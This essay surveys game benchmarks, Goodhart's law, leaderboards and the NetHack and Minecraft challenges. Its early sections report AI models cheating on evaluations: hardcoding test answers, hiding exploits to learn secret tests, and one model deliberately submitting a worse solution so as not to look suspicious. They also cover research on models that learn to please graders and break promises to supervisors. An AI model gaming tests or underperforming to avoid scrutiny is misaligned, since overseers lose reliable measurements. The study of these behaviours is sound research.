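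Similar behaviour is common outside purpose-built games. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AIs routinely write expected test answers directly into their code, train on the test set and downplay problems. METR, which evaluates frontier models, reports in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-made summary of a later METR report, gives a rough figure for early 2026 of cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. If a model succeeded on half of such tasks, counting the cheated runs as failures would lower its success rate from 50% to 42% or less.

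In METR's June 2026 evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with its ReAct harness. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. The paper also describes a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR investigated agents' misconduct in another evaluation in August 2026 and concluded that the agents mainly seemed to want to learn how the scoring worked.

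These cases don't give a reliable trend, because evaluators can count only the cheating they detect, and a higher rate of detected cheating may partly reflect better monitoring or harder tasks. But the cases do show that a frontier agent's success rate is hard to interpret unless someone has checked how the agent succeeded.

### Developers and the leaderboard

Developers can also make a score misleading, even if no model exploits flaws in the test. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by showing people answers from two anonymous models and asking which is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a handful of companies could privately test several versions of a model and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

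If Meta's 27 versions had all been equally good and the votes on them equally noisy, the best score would still have been about two standard deviations of error above their true level. The versions presumably did differ in quality, so private testing would also have helped Meta find the better ones. Fresh votes on the chosen version would remove the part of its lead that came from luck, but not any part that came from developers tuning it to voters' tastes.

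Access to arena data gives developers a chance to do that kind of tuning. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google had received 19.2% of all the arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%. It also found that even limited extra arena data could improve results on a test called ArenaHard by up to 112%. The researchers conclude that developers were overfitting to the arena, meaning that they were fitting its particular features instead of improving their models in general. But ArenaHard draws its questions from the same distribution as the arena, so the experiment doesn't show that the models failed to improve on other kinds of questions.

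The arena's operators replied that they invited all providers to submit more models for testing. They argued that if one company chose to test more models than another, that did not mean the operators had treated the second unfairly. This answers the complaint about fairness better than the one about accuracy, because picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result even if every company can do it.

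### Models that learn to please their grader

Training also optimises a score, and it may teach a model to pursue scores in general. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward-hacking. Reward-seeking means working out what would earn a high reward and acting on the answer. Reward-hacking means taking actions that earn a high reward but that the designers didn't intend. The boat was only reward-hacking, whereas a coding model that decides not to fake its test results because a grader would probably notice is only reward-seeking.

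That coding model would pass an honesty test. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeker behaves like a model with the intended aims as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader and measured how their behaviour changed.

They started with harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Using a language model, they generated thousands of memos, articles and other documents from a fictional world where the grader preferred one style and another authority preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then did ordinary coding tasks. The measure of reward-seeking was

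$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Here $p$ is the share of solutions that have a given style feature when the copy writing them believes the grader likes that feature and the other authority doesn't, and $q$ is the same share for the copy with the opposite beliefs. Each term is the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, which keeps differences visible when shares are close to 0 or 1. A positive result means the model follows what it believes the grader likes over what it believes the other authority likes.

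The authorities' preferences need to conflict. In early trials with documents about only one authority, models tended to assume that the others shared its preference, so a model that wrote what the grader liked might have been trying to please the user.

The researchers tested the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It identified the right authority in nearly every comparison. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this more to weak training of that model than to the method.

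They then applied the method to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew between the early and late stages, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or fictional European laws. The model's choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

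Another experiment was about honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

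The late model had broken the promise about as often before reading the documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that they taught it to lie. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour, and a model that is honest for this reason may stop being honest when it thinks nobody is grading.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that another group had trained to pass coding tests, but that had learned to edit the test files instead. On short Python tasks, the reward-hacking version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so gpt-oss-120b, at least, had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

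The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. Training may not always produce reward-seekers, or the method may not have worked properly on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times to get reliable results, and they warn that this makes a null result on a new model hard to interpret.

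There is a theoretical reason to expect reward-seeking from some kinds of training more than others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple formula for how a behaviour spreads in reinforcement learning. In each batch of attempts, its weight (on a logarithmic scale) grows by

$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar{A},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of attempts that include the behaviour, $\bar{A}$ is its average advantage in reward and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that depends on the training recipe. Imagine 100 batches that all come from one game. A trick that works in that game and a habit of asking what the grader wants could get equal support from all 100. If each batch comes from a different game, the trick gets support from one batch and the habit still gets it from 100.

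*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* had reached a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which reward-seeking could become dominant even if it was very rare at the start, as long as the training was diverse enough.

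This complicates efforts to make agents more general by training them on many games. Variety should discourage tricks that work in only one game, but every scored game also gives the agent another incentive to learn how scoring works.

### When the objective misleads the search

Goodhart's law concerns what a high score means. A separate argument against fixed objectives is that optimising directly for a high score can be a poor way to achieve one. The classic evidence comes from *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), in which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved neural networks to steer simulated robots through mazes. In each generation, their program copied the most successful networks with small random changes.

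In one version, success meant finishing close to the exit when time ran out. The other version, novelty search, ignored the exit and favoured robots that finished in places where few others had. Its score for a robot that finished at $x$ was

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x,\mu_i),$$

the average distance from $x$ to the $k$ nearest finishing points, $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$, of other robots in the current population and an archive of earlier ones. In both versions, a run succeeded if it produced a robot that reached the exit.

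On a medium-difficulty maze, novelty search needed about a third as many trials on average as the search that rewarded closeness to the exit. On a hard maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and the search for closeness in only 3. The hard maze had dead ends near the exit. A robot that finished in one of them scored well for closeness, and its descendants could do better only by first moving away from the exit, which lowered their score. Novelty search did not keep favouring these dead ends, because once a few robots had finished in one, finishing there again scored low for novelty.

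The result depends a good deal on the maze's design. Lehman and Stanley built the hard maze to make straight-line distance misleading. A score based on walking distance through the corridors would not have rewarded robots for entering dead ends, although computing it requires a map. An enclosed maze also has a limited number of places to finish, so a search for new ones will probably reach the exit eventually. When they opened the outer wall and let robots wander off, novelty search lost most of its advantage. Minecraft is much closer to the open maze, because it has endless new places to explore and few of them lead to a dragon.

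Novelty search also relies on a human choice of what counts as novel. Lehman and Stanley measured novelty by where a robot finished, which was relevant to reaching an exit. If they had measured it by the number of turns the robot made, the search would have favoured paths with unusual numbers of turns. The experiments make a good case against one plausible objective in a maze designed to defeat it, but they don't show that objectives in general are a mistake.

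### How much pressure is too much

Even noisy scores are still useful. In the contest with 100 entrants, the winner's skill averages 1.8, compared with 0 for a program chosen at random. With 10,000 entrants, the winning score rises to about 5.4 and the winner's skill to about 2.7. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same model and finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when the errors are normally distributed.

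The result changes if very large errors are more common than very great skill. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the paper shows that metric and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. A simpler example has a similar effect. Suppose that one program in 1,000 has found a loophole worth 10 extra points, regardless of its skill. The winner's average skill is then as follows:

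| Entrants | Without the loophole | With the loophole |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

With ten entrants, probably none has found the loophole, so it hardly matters. With 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one has, and that program will almost certainly win. A metric can therefore work well in a small trial and fail when many more people or programs use it. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it makes a very large number of attempts and repeats whatever earned points. *On Goodhart's law* suggests that the strong effect may apply to almost any algorithm in a complex environment that the algorithm itself changes, and Minecraft is such an environment.

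*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the turning point for language models. The experimenters optimised a model's answers against an imperfect automatic scorer and checked them with a better one, which stood in for human judgement. When they generated many answers and kept the one the imperfect scorer liked most, the better scorer's rating followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

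where $d$ measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the scorer. Quality improves until $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then declines, even though the imperfect scorer's rating keeps rising.

The formula describes models that did not try to manipulate the scorer, and the paper warned that it might break down once models were able to. This limit has become more important since 2022, because frontier models that look for hidden tests have reached that point. How far they can safely be optimised against a metric depends less on how accurate the metric is on ordinary answers than on whether it has a large loophole they can find.

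The pressure on a metric also depends on who is competing. The Gemini agents that killed the Ender Dragon put fairly little pressure on theirs, since a general-purpose coding agent had to succeed only once, at its own pace. If a hundred teams competed for a prize for the fastest kill, they would have good reason to build software that is useful only for killing dragons.

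## The case against competitions, and the case for them

A competition-style benchmark has public rules and a ranking on which teams compete for a place or a prize. A race among a hundred teams to kill the dragon would be one example. Critics have made at least four arguments against using such contests to study general capability. Past contests provide evidence for all four, but also for some of the replies.

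### Building in knowledge of one game

One argument against competitions is that a ranking rewards whoever scores highest by any means the rules allow. The easiest way to score well is often to write knowledge of the game into the program. Such knowledge is useless in other games, so winning is weak evidence of general capability.

*Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) describes an extreme example, a bot called SWAGGINZZZ that won NetHack in 2019 by predicting its random numbers. The win was the fastest ever on a popular public server, but the trick stopped working once the developers changed the code.

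The best-documented contest is the 2021 NetHack Challenge, which Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) describe in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*. To win NetHack, a player must descend about 50 levels, fetch an amulet and bring it back to the surface. Every game has a new dungeon, and death is permanent. Entrants could train a neural network, write a program by hand (a "symbolic" bot) or combine the two. The organisers received 631 submissions over 144 days and ran the finalists' programs on 4,096 games at a time.

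Symbolic bots took the top three places. The best one's median score was nearly three times that of the best neural entry, which itself relied heavily on hand-written rules. The leading symbolic team, AutoAscend, wrote separate routines for exploring, fighting and eating, none of which would help in Minecraft. In combat, its program scored 34 possible actions and chose the highest. When the character was fainting from hunger, the program made it pray, but never within 500 turns of its last prayer.

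Organisers can respond by writing rules against built-in knowledge. The organisers of the MineRL competitions, in which entrants built agents to find a diamond in Minecraft, made such rules stricter over time. Guss, Codel and Hofmann (2019) planned two rounds with different textures and shaders, and supplied over 60 million recorded steps of human play. Microsoft Research's *MineRL sample-efficient reinforcement learning challenge* (2020) lists the training limits as 8 million samples from the game and four days on a machine with a single graphics processor. In 2020 the organisers also scrambled the observations and actions with a neural network, so that entrants couldn't tell which number meant "wood" or "jump". By the 2021 contest, according to *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (2022), the rules prohibited manual programming of behaviour, and the organisers retrained each submission before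 the final evaluation.

These rules probably did make entries more general, but they also made the task very hard. More than 1,000 people registered in 2019, but the *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that no team obtained a diamond. Random exploration had almost no chance of finding one, because diamonds are rare and a player needs a series of tools to reach them. When no team completes the task, a competition can rank entrants only by how far they got.

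Another response is to measure the built-in knowledge instead of banning it. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models the same NetHack games with different controls. In one version, a model chose individual game commands, and in another it chose from 78 hand-written skills, such as exploring a level or leaving a shop. The skills raised average progress from 0.69% to 1.98% of the game and reduced the cost of running the models by 86%. Because the model was the same in both versions, the difference shows how much the skill library contributed.

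The incentive may also be changing. In January 2026 Kenny was still convinced that a language model would need a meticulously hand-made harness to win NetHack, but in September GPT-6 Astra won on its third attempt, using a harness it had written itself. Once a general model can write its own game-specific software, entering that model in a competition may be the easiest way to win. Astra's result is only a single win, though, and it was with a Valkyrie, one of the game's easier characters.

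### Ranking systems by partial progress

When nobody wins, the ranking depends on a measure of partial progress. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, has argued that such measures are misleading in principle. In his 2014 survey *Artificial General Intelligence*, he suggests why progress towards AGI is so hard to measure. His argument can be set out as follows:

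1. General intelligence depends on many parts, such as memory, perception and planning, that help one another. Goertzel calls this cognitive synergy.
2. A system that lacks some of the parts, or whose parts don't yet work together, performs badly.
3. For any test of partial progress, someone can therefore build a narrow system that does better than a half-finished general one.
4. Ranking by partial progress consequently draws researchers towards narrow systems.

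Suppose performance is the product of five abilities, each rated from 0 to 1. A project that raises all five from 0.3 to 0.6 improves its score from 0.002 to 0.08. A specialised program that scores 0.2 with a shortcut would still beat it, even though the general project would reach 0.59 if it could raise every ability to 0.9.

In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Adams, Goertzel and colleagues proposed an alternative, with seven broad scenarios as milestones, including learning to play unfamiliar video games. The variety should make it harder for a narrow system to do well, although ranking systems on each scenario would bring back the same problem.

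The NetHack Challenge fits this argument closely. Its organisers ranked entries first by number of wins, then by median in-game score. No entry won the game, so the median score decided the ranking. Hambro and colleagues report that the lowest possible winning score is 12,200, while the average winning game scores 6.98 million. Some expert players try to win with as few points as possible.

Using the median also had side effects. The contest rotated through NetHack's character roles, some strong, like the Samurai, and some weak, like the Tourist. One very high score hardly changes a median, so teams concentrated on raising their low scores. Some programs stayed on the top level of the dungeon, where weak characters were safer, though many then starved. Others quit after passing a certain score, because playing on for more points would only have used up the time limit. The leading neural entry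 ended 46% of its games by quitting. The winning median was 5,300, just above what NetHack players consider a beginner's score.

The ICLR blog post *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* argues that score is the wrong target. Monsters keep appearing on every level, so a player can earn points forever by killing them, and an agent that maximised its score would never finish the game.

Hambro and colleagues asked for better measures, and Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) supplied one in *BALROG*, a benchmark of six games for language models. They used a large set of recorded human games to estimate how often players win after reaching a given point. If $p_D(d)$ is the probability of winning after reaching dungeon level $d$, and $p_X(x)$ the probability after reaching experience level $x$, then an agent's progress is

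$$\text{progress} = \max\{p_D(d),\ p_X(x)\}.$$

The start of the game counts as 0% and a win as 100%. If 2% of players who reach a certain dungeon level go on to win, and 5% of those who reach a certain experience level do, an agent that has reached both scores 5%. An agent that stays on the first level and kills newts now scores very little.

The choice of measure affects results. In Cupiał and colleagues' experiment, skills multiplied the average in-game score by 3.8 but progress by only 2.9. BALROG's measure also has a weakness, because its probabilities describe human players, most of whom have collected good equipment by the time they reach a deep level. An agent that falls through a few trapdoors gets the same credit for depth without being any closer to winning. The measure also changes too rarely to guide learning, as ICLR Blogposts points out, and Cupiał and colleagues still used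 the in-game score as the reward when they trained models. ICLR Blogposts proposes rewarding each newly seen square of the map. Squares run out, unlike points, and agents trained this way reached deeper levels.

Replacing a score with a milestone doesn't prevent loopholes either. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent whose task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives between levels 4 and 9. It succeeded 40% of the time, which surprised the researchers until they watched it play. The agent stayed on the first level, killed a yellow mold and ate it, which made it hallucinate. Every monster on the screen then kept changing its appearance, and the agent completed the task by waiting until one near it looked like the Oracle.

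Goertzel's claim that someone can always build a better narrow system is plausible for a single game whose rules are public. It is much less plausible for a large set of tasks that entrants haven't seen, because a narrow system would need a shortcut for each. His claim that half-finished general systems perform badly now looks weak as a universal rule, since language models improved gradually on a wide range of tests.

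In NetHack, however, partial progress was a poor guide to which approach would eventually win. A researcher who followed the 2021 ranking would have written more rules by hand. The best language model that Paglieri and colleagues tested in 2024 made only 1.5% progress, which gave little reason to expect that a language model would win less than two years later.

Even complete success can come from something other than general capability. Ryan and colleagues report that a search tool from their company, Antithesis, can find a winning path within five minutes on nearly 80% of NetHack's random seeds, each of which fixes one version of the game. The tool, which is normally used to test software, explores many continuations of the same game. A player has only one life, so the tool's success rate isn't comparable with a player's.

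### Good benchmarks and brittle agents

Julian Togelius, who had helped Schaul design a game-based intelligence test, raised a different problem in his 2020 talk *Endless Frontiers?*. A benchmark needs a tightly defined task and stable conditions to compare agents fairly, but agents trained under stable conditions learn to depend on whatever never changes, so a good benchmark tends to produce brittle agents. For example, he said that agents "overfit badly" when trained on arcade-style games, which have fixed viewpoints and mostly static worlds.

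A small contest at the University of Debrecen shows the effect. In *Red Flower Hell*, Bátfai, Tutor and colleagues (2021) had students program Minecraft agents to collect red flowers in a gorge before lava reached them. The map stayed the same, so students knew where every flower was. Most agents walked in a spiral, and the best of these collected 53 flowers, more than the human record of 46. For the final phase, the organisers moved the contest to another place and added two slow zombies. In the previous phase, two of the sample agents had collected 28 and 27 flowers and finished 15th and 16th. In the new place, nine flowers were enough for third. Some of that drop must be due to the harder task, but Bátfai and colleagues also blame overfitting, and they recommend placing things at random in future.

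Their recommendation is the obvious reply to Togelius. A fair comparison requires all entrants to face the same distribution of worlds, but not the same individual worlds. In the NetHack Challenge, every game had a new dungeon and the character kept changing, so memorising a map was useless. Over 4,096 games, the differences in luck largely averaged out.

Generating dungeons at random removes one kind of brittleness but leaves others. Every dungeon came from the same generator, so no finalist met an unfamiliar monster or a changed rule. The task and the scoring also stayed the same, and teams fitted their programs to the scoring. Random maps therefore only partly answer Togelius's argument, which is convincing about fixed maps.

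Togelius still saw value in contests. In the same talk, he introduced the Generative Design in Minecraft Competition, in which programs build believable settlements. No simple formula defines a believable settlement, so the competition ranks entries but leaves the criterion of success open. He saw even more promise in agents that construct their own challenges.

### No benchmark contains everything

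The broadest objection applies to all benchmarks, with or without a prize. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues compare general benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street picture book. The museum is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world, but its rooms contain only what somebody chose to put there. The researchers argue that any set of tasks is likewise finite and reflects its makers' choices and circumstances. Calling such a set a test of general ability hides those choices, so a high score on it doesn't establish general ability.

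The issue is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. An average score can easily lack it. In BALROG, for example, Paglieri and colleagues averaged results over six games to measure how well language models act as agents. Google's Gemini models scored 0% on TextWorld, a set of text adventures about tasks such as cooking a meal, because Google's software interface kept flagging the game's harmless prompts as "unsafe". The zero, which lowered Gemini's average, was a fair result for anyone who wanted to use that interface, but it was almost no evidence of whether the models could carry out such tasks.

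Defenders of benchmarks can accept that no test covers everything. A test can still be useful, as a driving test is, provided that people don't exaggerate what it measures, either in its name or in their claims about it. NetHack results are good evidence of how well a system plays NetHack, but using them to predict performance elsewhere requires evidence of transfer, which is still limited for games. Adding more games doesn't solve this by itself, because designers tend to choose games that are popular, cheap to run and easy to score.

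I would add that a competition makes the error more tempting.

 A ranking produces a winner, and news of the winner travels further than the list of tasks.

### What shared tests make possible

The main argument for competitions is that they make results comparable. If every laboratory tests its own agent in its own version of a game, nobody can tell whether a higher score reflects a better method or an easier set-up. Because entrants in the NetHack Challenge all used the same software, the organisers could show that deep reinforcement learning had improved its median score nearly fivefold over a baseline from 2020, and that hand-written symbolic bots were still far ahead. The comparison also suggested that the bots led because their teams could write a long-term plan such as "Find Minetown" directly into the code, while learning agents had great trouble discovering one.

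Organisers can also run the tests themselves. In the NetHack Challenge, they ran each entry and the game in separate containers, so entrants' code couldn't alter the score. They evaluated three submissions in the final phase, which left much less room for luck than the 27 private versions Meta tried on Chatbot Arena.

Contests also produce code that other people can use. For MineRL, the company Preferred Networks wrote working versions of several learning algorithms, some of which nobody had replicated before. Microsoft Research says that about 40% of entries used code from Preferred Networks' software framework. All the winning solutions in ARC Prize 2026 were open source, according to Faisal (2026). Limits on computing power help people outside large companies take part, although they also exclude methods that work only at a large scale.

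### Does reusing a test wear it out?

A public ranking gives entrants feedback that they can use to fit their entries to the test. Statisticians can calculate how much damage this could do. Suppose a test has $n$ questions, such as pictures to label, and receives $k$ entries. An entry's error is the difference between its accuracy on the test and its accuracy on an unlimited supply of new questions of the same kind.

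If all the entries exist before anyone sees a score, the chance that a particular one is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The chance that any of the $k$ entries is that far off is at most $k$ times as large. To keep this chance small, $\varepsilon$ has to grow only like

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log k}{n}}.$$

If entrants adapt each new entry to earlier scores, the worst error can instead grow like

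$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

For 10,000 questions and 1,000 entries, these come to about 0.03 and 0.32. Both leave out constant factors, but a simple attack shows that the difference between them is real.

Suppose each question has two possible answers, and an attacker who knows none of the answers submits 1,000 sheets of random guesses and sees the score for each. The sheets score about 50% each, and the best will probably score about 51.6%. The attacker then reverses all the answers on every sheet that scored below 50%, which raises the average score to about 50.4%. Taking a majority vote on each question combines these small advantages into a sheet that scores about 60%, although the attacker would still average 50% on new questions.

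Real contests have produced nothing this bad. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare programs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the programs' ranking hardly changed. Each extra point on the old test came with slightly more than one on the new test, whereas recent gains should have shrunk if researchers had merely been fitting the old photographs. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell probably because the new photographs were a little harder.

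*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examines more than 100 contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Kaggle shows entrants a public ranking during a contest and bases the final ranking on data it has held back. If entrants had overfitted badly, their public scores would have been much higher than their final ones. The paper reports little evidence of this.

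Several factors probably explain why practice falls so far short of the worst case. Entrants want programs that work, so they start from training data and sensible ideas instead of random guesses. Websites often limit how many entries a team can submit, which reduces the feedback. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt showed in 2019 that having many possible labels also weakens the attack, and ImageNet has 1,000 labels.

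Programs also tend to make similar mistakes. If two programs were each right on 75% of pictures and their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 62.5% of them. Mania and colleagues (2019) found that real ImageNet programs agree much more often than they would if their mistakes were unrelated. A thousand similar programs therefore offer far fewer chances for one to score well by luck than a thousand unrelated ones, and an unusually easy set of pictures raises all their scores, so the ranking stays much the same.

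### From labelled pictures to game worlds

This is good evidence that a contest can keep a useful ranking after years of reuse. The nearest equivalent in games is a fresh set of worlds from the same generator. Agents should do at least as well there, because a generator can supply new worlds for every evaluation. But the NetHack Challenge used new dungeons, and its scores were still misleading because teams had found ways to earn points that didn't bring them closer to winning. Adding more dungeons wouldn't have revealed this, since the teams hadn't fitted their programs to particular ones.

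An agent can also change the world that determines its score, while an image classifier can't change the picture or its label. In the first phase of Red Flower Hell, where the rules allowed any trick, one student's program replaced the lava with water, which carried the flowers down to the agent. The agent that mistook a monster for the Oracle earned its score by changing only its own perception. Kaggle's figures come from contests where such moves were mostly impossible, so they can't be used to estimate how often capable agents would make them.

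Agents' scores are usually noisier as well, because each game is long and expensive. Cupiał and colleagues averaged GPT-5's results over 32 games per task. For 14 models tested on 32 games each, even the formula for entries fixed in advance gives 0.29, nearly as much as the worst case for 1,000 adaptive entries on 10,000 questions. A five-point lead would therefore mean very little, but large differences are still meaningful. With the hand-written skills, GPT-5 reached the fourth dungeon level in 84% of games, against 3% without them.

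Finally, Recht and colleagues compared programs on the same job, using new pictures of the same kind. If the score is sound, their result supports trusting a NetHack ranking in new NetHack dungeons, but it gives no reason to expect the same order in another game. To test whether the order holds, organisers would have to enter the ranked programs in games written after the contest. AutoAscend, which won the last contest, couldn't play them.

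## Minecraft: from collecting a diamond to defeating the Ender Dragon

NetHack comes with a score, and entrants in its contest tailored their programs to it. Minecraft has no such target, and players can ignore its ending for years, so researchers have to choose their own goals. Between 2019 and 2026, those goals went from collecting one diamond to defeating the Ender Dragon. Each system that made progress had a different kind of help, so the results are hard to rank against each other.

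Two other features made Minecraft the standard open world for this research. The game generates a new landscape for every world, so an agent can't rely on remembering where things are. Its tools also form a long chain. A player breaks trees for wood and makes a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, then makes a stone pickaxe to mine iron ore. A furnace turns the ore into iron, which the player uses to make a pickaxe that can mine a diamond.

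A chain like this is very hard to learn by trial and error. Suppose it has twelve steps, and an untrained program has a one-in-ten chance of completing each step before time runs out. If only the last step is rewarded, the program earns the reward about once in $10^{12}$ attempts. If every step earns a small reward, the program gets its first reward in about one attempt in ten, and once it has learned the first step, it can start practising the second.

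Defeating the Ender Dragon requires far more than collecting a diamond. Faldor and colleagues divide the task into thirteen large steps across three dimensions, which are separate maps joined by portals. Players gather materials and make tools in the Overworld, then collect blaze rods and pearls in the Nether. They turn these into Eyes of Ender, which point towards an underground stronghold and open the portal inside it. The portal leads to the End, where the dragon lives.

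### MineDojo's tasks and its library

Before Fan and colleagues released MineDojo in 2022, researchers could not easily set defeating the dragon as a task. Their main platform, MineRL, which was also used for the diamond contests, natively supported only the Overworld. MineDojo added the game's other two dimensions, including the End, where the dragon lives. It also gave agents the same observations and actions for every task, whereas MineRL had tailored them to each one.

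MineDojo's automatically scored goals cover survival, gathering materials, making tools and combat. Fan and colleagues generated them from templates, varying features such as the terrain and the player's starting equipment. One of these goals, "obtain 1 diamond", is the whole MineRL diamond challenge. They wrote 216 of the creative tasks themselves, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and had the language model GPT-3 propose another 302. The set was open in principle, because a language model could keep proposing tasks, but any published version is fixed. Faldor and colleagues note that MineDojo also named a "moonshot" goal, defeating the Ender Dragon after starting barehanded in a fresh world.

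People learn Minecraft from other players, so Fan and colleagues gave MineDojo a library for agents to learn from: over 730,000 narrated videos, 6,735 wiki pages and more than 340,000 Reddit posts. They also used GPT-3 to generate hints for some tasks, but the quality was mixed. The hint for bringing a pig into the Nether was to attach a lead to the pig and then right-click the portal with the lead, which does nothing in the game.

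MineCLIP, a model trained on the videos, compares the last 16 frames of play with a sentence such as "shear sheep to obtain wool" and returns a number for how well they match. Researchers can use this number as a reward instead of writing a reward function for every task. Agents trained this way solved most of the 12 tasks in the experiment.

Fan and colleagues also based their scoring of creative tasks on a model of this kind, which calls for caution because of Goodhart's law. An agent trained to raise a similarity score might find a view that the model rates as similar to sheep-shearing without shearing anything. The scores agreed well with human judgement on the tasks the researchers checked, but that agreement might not hold under much heavier training.

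### Two routes to the diamond

Video PreTraining, a 2022 project by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, also relied on online videos. These videos don't record which keys the players pressed, so the team hired people to play for about 2,000 hours while software logged their key presses and mouse movements. The team trained one model on these recordings to infer each action from the frames before and after it. That model then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, and a second model learned from the labelled video to predict a player's next action.

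The second model was then trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for collecting items needed to make a diamond pickaxe. It crafted the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes. This rate is low, but the agent used the same controls as a human player, including dragging items around the crafting screen with the mouse. Reinforcement learning earned almost no reward when the model had not first been trained on the videos.

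DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, learned without any examples of human play. It builds a model of how the game responds to its actions and practises on that model's predictions. The researchers did make the task easier by rewarding it for each of twelve items leading up to the diamond and letting it craft with single commands where a person would need several clicks. They also made blocks break faster, because a program that still acts almost at random rarely holds a button down for long enough.

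According to Scientific American, the team restarted the game every 30 minutes so that Dreamer would learn general rules instead of getting used to one configuration. Dreamer needed about nine days of continuous play, or about 430 half-hour games, to find a diamond. Expert players take 20 to 30 minutes, but they have already learned the game, whereas Dreamer started from scratch.

It isn't obvious which of the two results is more impressive. Dreamer would get credit under Chollet's measure of intelligence for starting with so little knowledge, but it also had an easier version of the task. Neither system was close to finishing the game. Jeff Clune, who had worked on Video PreTraining, told Scientific American that defeating the dragon was an even bigger goal.

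### Twenty-seven hours to the dragon

The four Gemini 4 Argon agents that killed the dragon in October 2026 worked without step-by-step rewards. They had the goal and the general instructions that Faldor and colleagues use for any environment, which are to check the result of each action, build reusable tools and record lessons in a shared memory.

Nobody assigned the agents roles. Ten minutes in, one playing as janesick proposed a division of labour in the game's chat, and within a minute another, auratian, proposed a different one. The team had iron tools, diamonds and a working portal to the Nether within two hours. No team in the 2019 contest had found a diamond, but for these agents it was an early step towards defeating the Ender Dragon.

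The agents progressed more slowly in the Nether. They had 15 pearls after five and a half hours, but bringing blaze powder home took them more than six. On one trip janesick burned to death while carrying twelve pieces of it. A fireball from a Ghast, a flying monster, destroyed another pile of items. Then auratian posted a rule for the team, and janesick followed with the cause and a fix.

janesick then located the stronghold from the flight of two Eyes of Ender, recording their positions every 50 milliseconds. If the throws start at $P_1$ and $P_2$ and the eyes fly in directions $u_1$ and $u_2$, the estimated location is where the two lines meet:

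$$P_1 + t_1u_1 = P_2 + t_2u_2 .$$

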